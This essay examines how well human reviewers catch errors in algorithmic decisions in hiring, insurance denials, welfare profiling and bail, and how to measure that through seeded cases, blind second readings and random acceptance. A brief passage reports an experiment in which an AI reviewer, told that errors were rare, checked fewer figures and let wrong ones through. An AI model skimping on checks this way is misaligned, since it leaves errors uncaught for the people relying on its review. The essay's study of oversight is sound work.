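Suppose A had marked every application before seeing the score, put 60 of the 80 wrongly rejected people down for interview, and kept to that verdict for 36 of them. A's relative self-reliance would be 36/60, or 60%. Of the 44 missed errors, A never noticed 20, and noticed 24 but changed the verdict after seeing the score. Training in how to read applications might help with the 20 but would do little for the 24, where A already knew enough and automation bias is the likelier explanation.

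Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice that was wrong half the time. Among those who received the advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. They resisted most of the advice, whether it was good or bad, which their final accuracy of 54% would not have revealed.

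Not all studies count over-reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that about half followed an older convention, under which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. By that convention A over-relies in 44 of 80 cases (55%), compared with 24 of 60 (40%) by Schemmer's. Figures for two tools or two offices are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition. Raees and Papangelis also report that 20 of the studies used mostly lay participants, so the results may not apply to professionals.

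Asking reviewers for a first decision takes extra time and slightly changes the review being measured. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workflows have no such step, and that people may cling to their first guess once they have recorded it. An employer could reasonably ask for first decisions on a sample of files, but the results may not describe how reviewers handle the rest.

A score that pools good and bad advice can hide whether reviewers catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice, written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants had become more willing to accept the advice but no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

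*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. On B's cases, a reviewer with no ability to spot errors would do best by never overruling the AI, which would leave 80 errors. B's total is 112, and the other 32 come from overruling at all.

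### Finding out which rejections were wrong

A real employer does not have the figure of 80 given in the example. The employer will soon learn, without any effort, that A's overrules were mostly right and B's mostly wrong, because the 40 applicants whom each manager overrules into an interview turn out to be suitable or not. The employer does not get this information about the 760 people whose rejections each manager confirmed, and has to collect new evidence to learn how many of those rejections were errors.

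One method is to add *seeded cases*, which have a known correct answer, to the ordinary queue. The employer might take the application of a successful payroll officer, change the name and details, and attach a score of 48 and the word "reject". Someone then has to intercept any letter the case generates. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists a similar "mystery shopping" exercise as an optional measure. The organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether the reviewer disagrees.

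If A catches 27 of 60 seeded errors, A's estimated catch rate is 45%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60), or about 13 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anything from 32% to 58%. Testing with 60 errors is enough to distinguish A from B, who would catch about three, but not from a colleague who catches 55%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

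The estimate also gives a rough idea of how many real errors there were. If A catches 45% of errors and has caught 36 real ones, there were probably about 36 ÷ 0.45 = 80 in total. Given the margin of error, the total could be from about 60 to 110. All of this assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the natural ones.

It is difficult to plant errors that are hard enough to test a reviewer. The first version of the benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests AI systems on scientific papers, contained 100 planted errors so basic that the models quickly maxed out the test. Better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader had to notice what was missing. In hiring, that would mean planting some files where the proof of experience is in an attachment the tool ignored, as well as files where it is in the first line.

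A set made up only of errors has another flaw, because a reviewer who overruled everything would get full marks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) avoids this by using a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. It also grades the planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. An employer can likewise add sound rejections to the queue, but 60 would be too few to learn much about A, who wrongly overrules fewer than one in a hundred. The interviews are a better source for that figure.

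A second method is the blind second decision, in which another qualified person judges a random sample of the files without seeing the score or the first manager's decision, since either might sway the verdict. The sample must include confirmed rejections, because all of the missed errors are among them. Lijo similarly wants a blind audit after the work is finished.

Second readers make mistakes too. Suppose one reads all 760 of A's confirmed rejections, spots all 44 errors, and wrongly objects to 5% of the 716 sound decisions. Those roughly 36 wrong objections would make up nearly half of the disagreements, so a third person has to settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors. If both readers make the same mistake, it will go undetected because they won't disagree.

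An audit sample can also contain no errors even when the full set of cases does. Lijo applies the standard statistical result that if *k* audited cases contain no errors, the error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *k* at 95% confidence. If the second reader found nothing wrong in 60 confirmed rejections, the rate could still be almost 5%, or about 37 people out of 760.

Both methods need an agreed standard of what counts as wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). A tool's provider sets minimum selection rates as its test of fairness, and the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, although one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The employer's reviewer may not consider the result unfair, and it is unclear whether the provider's view binds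 the reviewer. If the reviewer lets the result stand, whether that counts as a missed error or a sound decision depends on whose standard is used.

### Rejected people whose work nobody sees

If a wrong rejection means turning down someone who would have done the job well, rereading the file cannot establish whether a rejection was wrong, because the employer sees only how the people it hired perform.

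Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved on release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

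The most direct remedy is to accept some rejected cases at random. The employer must first record the manager's decisions so that the draw doesn't influence them. It then draws 40 of the 800 recommended rejections at random and interviews those people, whatever the tool and the manager concluded. Because the selection is random, the 40 are a fair sample of all 800, including people nobody would have picked.

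Random acceptance is slow. A draw of 40 would contain about four wrong rejections, of which A might have caught two. The employer would need about 600 random interviews to collect the 60 errors that seeding supplies at once. Interviews also don't show how someone would perform over a year in the job, so measuring performance would mean hiring some of these people. An insurer could pay a few denied claims at random, which costs money but harms no claimant. In a hospital queue, moving one patient up moves others down, so a blind second reading of low-ranked files is easier to defend.

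### Rare errors and watched reviewers

A catch rate measured when 10% of a tool's recommendations are wrong may fall once the tool improves. Lijo's mathematical model shows why even a sensible worker would check less. If workers weigh their own time against the cost of the errors they miss, the best checking time is κ ln(*q* ÷ *q*†). Here *q* is the tool's error rate, κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, and *q*† is the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes and *q*† is about 0.85%, so the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each case when 10% are wrong, and less than one minute when 1% are.

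This calculation describes an ideal worker, and Lijo's only experiment testing it used an AI reviewer. When Lijo told the AI that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may respond less abruptly, but a manager who has opened 200 files without finding a mistake has a reason to skim the next one.

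The same reviewing skill is also less useful when errors are rare. If only eight of the 800 rejections were wrong and manager A worked exactly as before, A would catch about four, miss about four and wrongly overrule about four sound rejections. The result would be slightly more errors than with no review, even though A's d′ would still be 2.4.

Seeding errors can change how carefully managers review. Planting 60 errors in a single batch of 800 raises the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to 16%, and managers who keep finding mistakes may start to look harder. Planting ten in each of six batches raises the share only to 11%.

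Managers who know that a test is under way may also look harder, so the 45% may be closer to their best work than to their usual work. A secret programme would be hard to sustain and would probably damage relations with staff. An employer can announce that it plants test files without revealing which they are, but the files then have to pass for real ones. Managers will learn to recognise them if, for example, every test applicant has the same unusually tidy CV.

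Activity logs can help check this. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers to 77 people and recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. People who let less of the misinformation through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let more through copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. The participants knew they were in a study and had been warned that careless work might reduce their pay, so they may well check less carefully outside the study. In the payroll office, a similar log would show whether the manager opened the applicant's certificate. Managers who open it in nine out of ten seeded files but three out of ten ordinary ones have worked out which files are the test.

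## What records of working systems show

Published records of working systems rarely report what share of the AI's errors reviewers caught. They more often report how many cases a reviewer handled, how often reviewers overrode the AI, or how appeals turned out. Some come from lawsuits in which the two sides disagree about what the reviewer did. But the records often show what information reviewers had, and therefore whether the model's reasoning was the main thing they lacked.

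### Rejected job applicants in Britain

The manager in the ICO's example only glanced at the "red" candidates, although the tool supplied each candidate's colour band and answers, and the manager's training said to review every score. The manager gave priority to the green candidates and perhaps looked at some of the amber ones.

Most of the employers who spoke to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for its 2026 findings believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO said the evidence suggested otherwise. These employers required managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. However, employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers at all. It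 cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The regulator gives no override rate, so its findings do not show how many red candidates deserved an interview. But they show that giving managers the evidence does not ensure they read it. If the same dashboard had also explained each red score, managers might well not have read the explanations either.

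### Cigna's denials in batches

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reportedly had much less to look at. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial, and a company doctor signs off the denials electronically in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds.

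Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. At that speed, nobody could have compared a claim with a medical record. The documents don't show how often doctors refused to sign a denial, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate.

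The reasoning behind these denials was easy to find. PxDx applied a list, so a doctor who wanted to know why it had flagged a claim could have looked up the diagnosis and the procedure. But the doctors lacked the patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to cover it as not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. That review required the record and a medical standard, but no knowledge of PxDx.

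To judge whether the list itself was too strict, a doctor would have needed to see many claims together, not just the one under review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, which it was then paying for without review. Its officials estimated that with this change Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test. Doctors reviewing single claims had no part in that decision.

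Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, but he also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. In court, Cigna has called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed misunderstand how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

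The plaintiffs allege that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, but no court has yet found this to be true. The figure appears as an allegation in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and a judge generally takes allegations as true when deciding a motion to dismiss. The judge let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward for some of the plaintiffs, Courthouse News reported. The plans' terms said that a "medical director" would decide what was medically necessary, which Mondaq describes as central to the ruling.

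The court's one finding of fact favoured Cigna. The judge concluded that PxDx had never processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the policy applied, and that these three had no such letter. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. The three knew their claims had been refused, and at least one believed the refusal was wrong under Cigna's published policy, but they could not tell from outside what had produced it.

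The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and both sides had agreed that Cigna's witnesses would be questioned jointly with the lawyers in a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

### Who decides when nH Predict is in use?

The dispute over nH Predict is about whether there was a machine decision to review at all. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. A proposed class action accuses UnitedHealth, America's largest provider of private Medicare plans, of using the tool in place of doctors to end coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his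 family then paid for almost a year of care, until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the industry.

UnitedHealth describes how coverage ends very differently. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals) and about 122 physicians called medical directors. The coordinators see the predictions and can approve a stay but not deny one. They refer doubtful cases to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only these physicians deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. If so, an override rate for the tool would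 mean little, because nobody treats its estimate as a recommendation to deny.

The tool could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the tool's estimates to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay, though they have the final say on the schedule. If the estimate is 19 days for one patient and 30 for another, the first may come up for review, and possibly for denial, 11 days sooner, even if the physician who decides has never seen either number. This is an inference from the company's description, and nobody has proved that it happened. Potter also reports, citing earlier press coverage of internal documents, that naviHealth had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days and that staff who missed it risked discipline. That would give coordinators a reason to follow the estimate whatever was in the patient's file.

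The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) set out what UnitedHealth must disclose about nH Predict. UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs wrongly assumed the tool made coverage decisions. The magistrate judge left that question for later, but required documents on how the tool works, what its developers meant it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, and on its internal AI review board. It does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. The surviving claims rest on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the judge evidently thought the parties could argue about who made them without that material.

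The order also cites an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' case, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the increase, because naviHealth took over managing this care at the same time. New staff and procedures might have raised the rate even without the tool's predictions.

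In the latest ruling affecting the pleadings, on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but it denies the substance of the claims and points out that no court has certified a class. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on the merits.

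### Why successful appeals do not give an error rate

Press and social media posts often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter explains that the number comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 patients refused coverage, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have looked again at the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate across all denials could be almost anything.

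Much better figures exist for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Insurers must report how often they refuse *prior authorization*, which is approval for treatment before the patient receives it. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The data do not separate requests assessed by software from the rest, so these rates are not specific to AI.

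Of every 1,000 refusals, then, about 115 led to an appeal, and the insurer reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. The other 885 stood without a second look. If none of those 885 was wrong, 9% of all refusals were wrong. If a tenth of them were, the figure is 18%, and if half were, it is 54%. (These sums count every reversal as an error, which is generous to the critics.)

People who appeal differ from people who don't. They have to know that they can appeal and be well enough to do it, and it helps to have a large bill and a doctor who will write a letter. Many of them probably have stronger cases than average, which would make 80.7% too high for refusals in general. But selection can also make the figure too low, since people too ill to fill in a form may have had the strongest claims. An appeal can also add evidence. KFF notes that a reversal may mean that the insurer should have approved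 the request at once, or that the first request lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In the second case, the first reviewer may have judged the file correctly.

Success rates vary so much between groups that no single correction would fix the problem:

| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
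| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| – ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| – hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| – medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The pattern for medical equipment in traditional Medicare is what one would expect if only people with very good cases appealed. Kaiser's members appealed about as rarely but won much less often. Unusually, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so fewer of its refusals may result from missing paperwork.

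Medicare Advantage records suggest that some refusals nobody appeals could be appealed successfully. The share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. If people had already been appealing nearly all of the clear mistakes in 2019, the additional appeals should have succeeded less often. This is only weak evidence, because the mix of requests and insurers also changed. Re-examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would show whether they include such cases.

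Low appeal rates also reduce an insurer's incentive to review claims carefully. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to documents ProPublica obtained. An insurer that expects so few appeals saves money on most of its wrong denials, and its reviewers rarely hear about the errors they missed.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

Three European public systems are well known for how seldom officials changed the software's result. From 2014, Polish labour offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile, and the counsellor could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported in 2015 that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal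 ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended the profiling the following year.

In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and the rating can influence decisions on parole. Staff changed 3.2% of the ratings, according to Spanish press reports in 2021. Catalonia was still using the system in 2024, when Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published a critical study of it.

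Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Eticas found in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise a rating that was too low, which gave the woman more protection, but could not lower one that was too high. The interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

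None of these rates shows how many errors the officials caught, for the same reasons as with managers A and B. The Polish rate is still hard to justify, because counsellors corrected at most 0.58% of the profiles, and a short questionnaire is very unlikely to have put more than 99% of unemployed people in the right group. The counsellors had also met each person, so they knew things that the software did not. Hidden reasoning may have contributed to the low rate, but lack of time and reluctance to contradict an official result would also have lowered it.

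### When reviewers noticed that a score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to a seeded test. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear the caller's account, consult county records, and see a risk score that a statistical model calculates from those records. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff sometimes unknowingly saw a different score from the one the model should have produced.

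In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the two sets of scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had shown staff the faulty inputs, but the call and the records often gave them enough information to notice that a score looked wrong.

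This is the best evidence from a working system that people can catch some errors without the model's reasoning. However, "wrong" here means different from the properly calculated score, which might itself be mistaken about a child. The staff also overrode only some of the faulty scores, and the county could not learn from their overrides what had gone wrong in the software. Like the payroll manager with Marta's unread certificate, they successfully challenged outcomes when the fault was in the process.

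Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can use or ignore the candidates their software recommends, and they can search the full database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The software recommends candidates for each vacancy by matching the text of the advert to the text of each CV. The database hides names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

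Gender balance was measured by whether qualified women and qualified men were equally likely to be selected. Recruiters who searched by hand produced more balanced lists than the software did alone. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who first looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates. More deliberation was also associated with better balance. The recruiters could not see candidates' gender, so it seems unlikely that they were deliberately correcting for it. A more varied search may have been enough to improve the balance.

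Jobindex's recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy. Unlike the payroll manager, who only worked down a ranking, they could find people the software had left off its list by searching by hand, but they had no explanation of why it had left them out.

Recruiters in this comparison chose when to consult the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the vacancies with the most balanced lists may have differed from the start. A balanced list is not necessarily a list of the best candidates, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired. It records whether candidates responded, but Zhao and Wei (2026) caution in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, that such behavioural data mix up what people were shown, what they wanted and whether they were qualified. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

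*Discretion in Hiring*, a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, tracked what happened after hiring at 15 companies, and its results were much less favourable to human judgment. The companies had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work that marked applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers stayed about 15% longer once a company had introduced the test. Managers made an exception when they hired, for example, a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

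If managers had known something useful that the test missed, their exceptions should have improved the results. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, though, and a manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a better worker. The result also concerns managers' general habits, so some individual exceptions may have been right. Still, it fits the finding that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had a caller's account of the child's situation, which the model did not use, and some of the scores they rejected were faulty. The hiring managers, by contrast, were overriding a test that worked, and it is not clear that they had anything better to go on than their impression of the applicant.

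## Overruling a recommendation that comes without reasons

Records of working systems rarely show what the same reviewers would have done with different advice, but experiments can, because the researcher controls the advice. Two experiments gave people biased recommendations about job candidates, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. Participants saw which candidates the AI recommended, but not why.

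With no recommendations, or unbiased ones, participants were about equally likely to pick mostly white or mostly non-white candidates. When the AI recommended only the two white candidates for a high-status job, the estimated chance that a participant's picks were mostly white rose to 90%. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, that chance fell to 9%. Participants matched milder bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but recommending candidates of only one race seems obviously biased, and participants still usually followed those recommendations.

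The European Commission's research centre ran the other experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had done a five-minute adding task and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The hiring professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had added well, and the banking professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more.

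Some of the professionals worked alone. Others had help from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those with AI help which kind they had. The screen also graded each of the applicant's characteristics, so these reviewers knew much more about the AI's reasoning than Wilson's participants did.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, whether or not the advice was discriminatory. The advice still affected which sex they favoured. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. But their own preferences, such as for applicants of their own nationality, influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

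Several differences could explain the gap between 90% and 55%. Wilson's candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer anyone and a recommendation could decide their choice. The Commission's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals preferences of their own. The professionals also had money at stake. The measures differ too. Anyone who accepted both of a severely biased AI's picks in Wilson's experiment had to add a third person, and the resulting list leaned in the direction of the AI's bias. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

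In the experiments, however, reviewers hardly distinguished biased advice from fair advice. Wilson's participants followed biased advice in either direction. In the Commission's experiment, most professionals would have earned more by following either the fair or the biased AI than they did by making their own choices. Professionals who cared only about the money should therefore have followed both, while those who cared about discrimination should have followed the fair one more often. As a group, they did neither, although they overruled the AI far more often than the officials in Poland, Catalonia or Spain.

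### Overruling often without overruling well

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some of them also saw explanations. They overruled correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Although the total of 30.5% was close to the AI's 25% error rate, participants were right in only about 64% of trials. They would have been right in 75% if they had accepted every recommendation.

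These people were slightly better than chance at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. They overruled 39% of the wrong ones and 28% of the right ones. But right recommendations were three times as common, so this was not enough to make overruling worthwhile.

The American bail judges described earlier had plenty of information, including reports on the facts the algorithm used. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. In other places, judges have mainly overruled recommendations in order to detain people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring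 Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override release recommendations this way.

Reviewers have done better when they had a definite standard to apply. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some. Each recommendation concerned a particular requirement, so the task resembled checking Marta's application against the advert.

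The payroll manager, who has the score and the application but no reasons, could try five things:

| What the manager does | Marta's unread certificate | Owen's six-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Decides before seeing the score | Finds that the result is wrong | Misses it |
| Checks what the tool read | Finds the cause | Misses it |
| Looks for evidence the tool lacked | Finds that the result is wrong | May help Owen, but misses the deduction |
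| Compares similar cases | Finds the cause if many scans failed | Gives grounds for suspicion |
| Resubmits the file with one fact changed | Finds the cause | Measures it, if somebody thinks of the gap |

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

If the manager records a verdict before the score appears, the score cannot influence how the manager reads the application. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of consumer reviews swayed people most when the summary was negative and when they saw it before the reviews. This finding about shopping may not apply to hiring, but a rejection at the top of the manager's screen is also negative and seen first.

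Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a justification for it, with AI recommendations that were misleading half the time. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had first recorded their own answer got both parts right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out that answering first makes people less accurate when the advice is good.

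People may abandon a good first judgment, however. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to read witness statements and judge how likely it was that a defendant was guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. When both groups then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, 43.2% of the first group and 34.2% of the second gave the right answer, a difference that was not significant. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright. About 45% chose "medium", halfway between the AI's view and the evidence. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found that the advantage of judging first disappeared once people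 had seen the wrong advice.

An employer might therefore want the manager's first verdict to affect the decision even after the manager has seen the score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied such a procedure in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 existing judgments from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Overall, it was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice in the usual way.

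But the procedure was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the person's own first answer was right, people who then saw the AI's advice kept their answer in 80% of cases. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47%. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the second person tended to make the same mistake. The overall gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right, which were more common. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of those, while people who saw its advice switched to its answer in only 34%. An employer mainly worried about wrongly rejecting applicants might reasonably prefer to let the manager's initial decision to interview stand.

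Marta would benefit from either arrangement, because the manager would mark her for interview before seeing her score of 48. Owen might not benefit, because a manager who judges him first may well write "borderline" and then follow the score of 57, as Wilson's participants seem to have done with equally qualified candidates. The deduction would then determine the outcome even though the manager had read his application with an open mind.

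### Checking what the tool read

The manager could also compare the application with the data that the tool took from it. If the screen shows "certificate: none", the manager can open the scan to see what went wrong, and the employer can then look for other unread scans. The same check catches mistyped dates and somebody else's records. The manager doesn't need to know how the tool weighs the data, but the screen has to show the data.

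Such a check might have caught the software fault that produced wrong child welfare scores in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or very close to the correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 20, so they would not have looked odd. A zero next to a record of several earlier investigations would have looked odd whatever its effect on the score. However, the county's records on each case contain hundreds of items, too many to check during a call. Somebody would have to choose the few worth displaying, which takes some knowledge of which inputs matter to the score.

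This check would find nothing wrong in Owen's case, because he was out of work for fourteen months and the tool read his dates correctly.

### Looking for evidence the tool lacked

A manager can phone a referee, ask Marta for a clearer copy of her certificate, or read a covering letter that the tool ignores. The professionals in the Commission's study thought they were most useful here, in judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They were not necessarily right, since they were partly following their own biases when they departed from the AI's advice.

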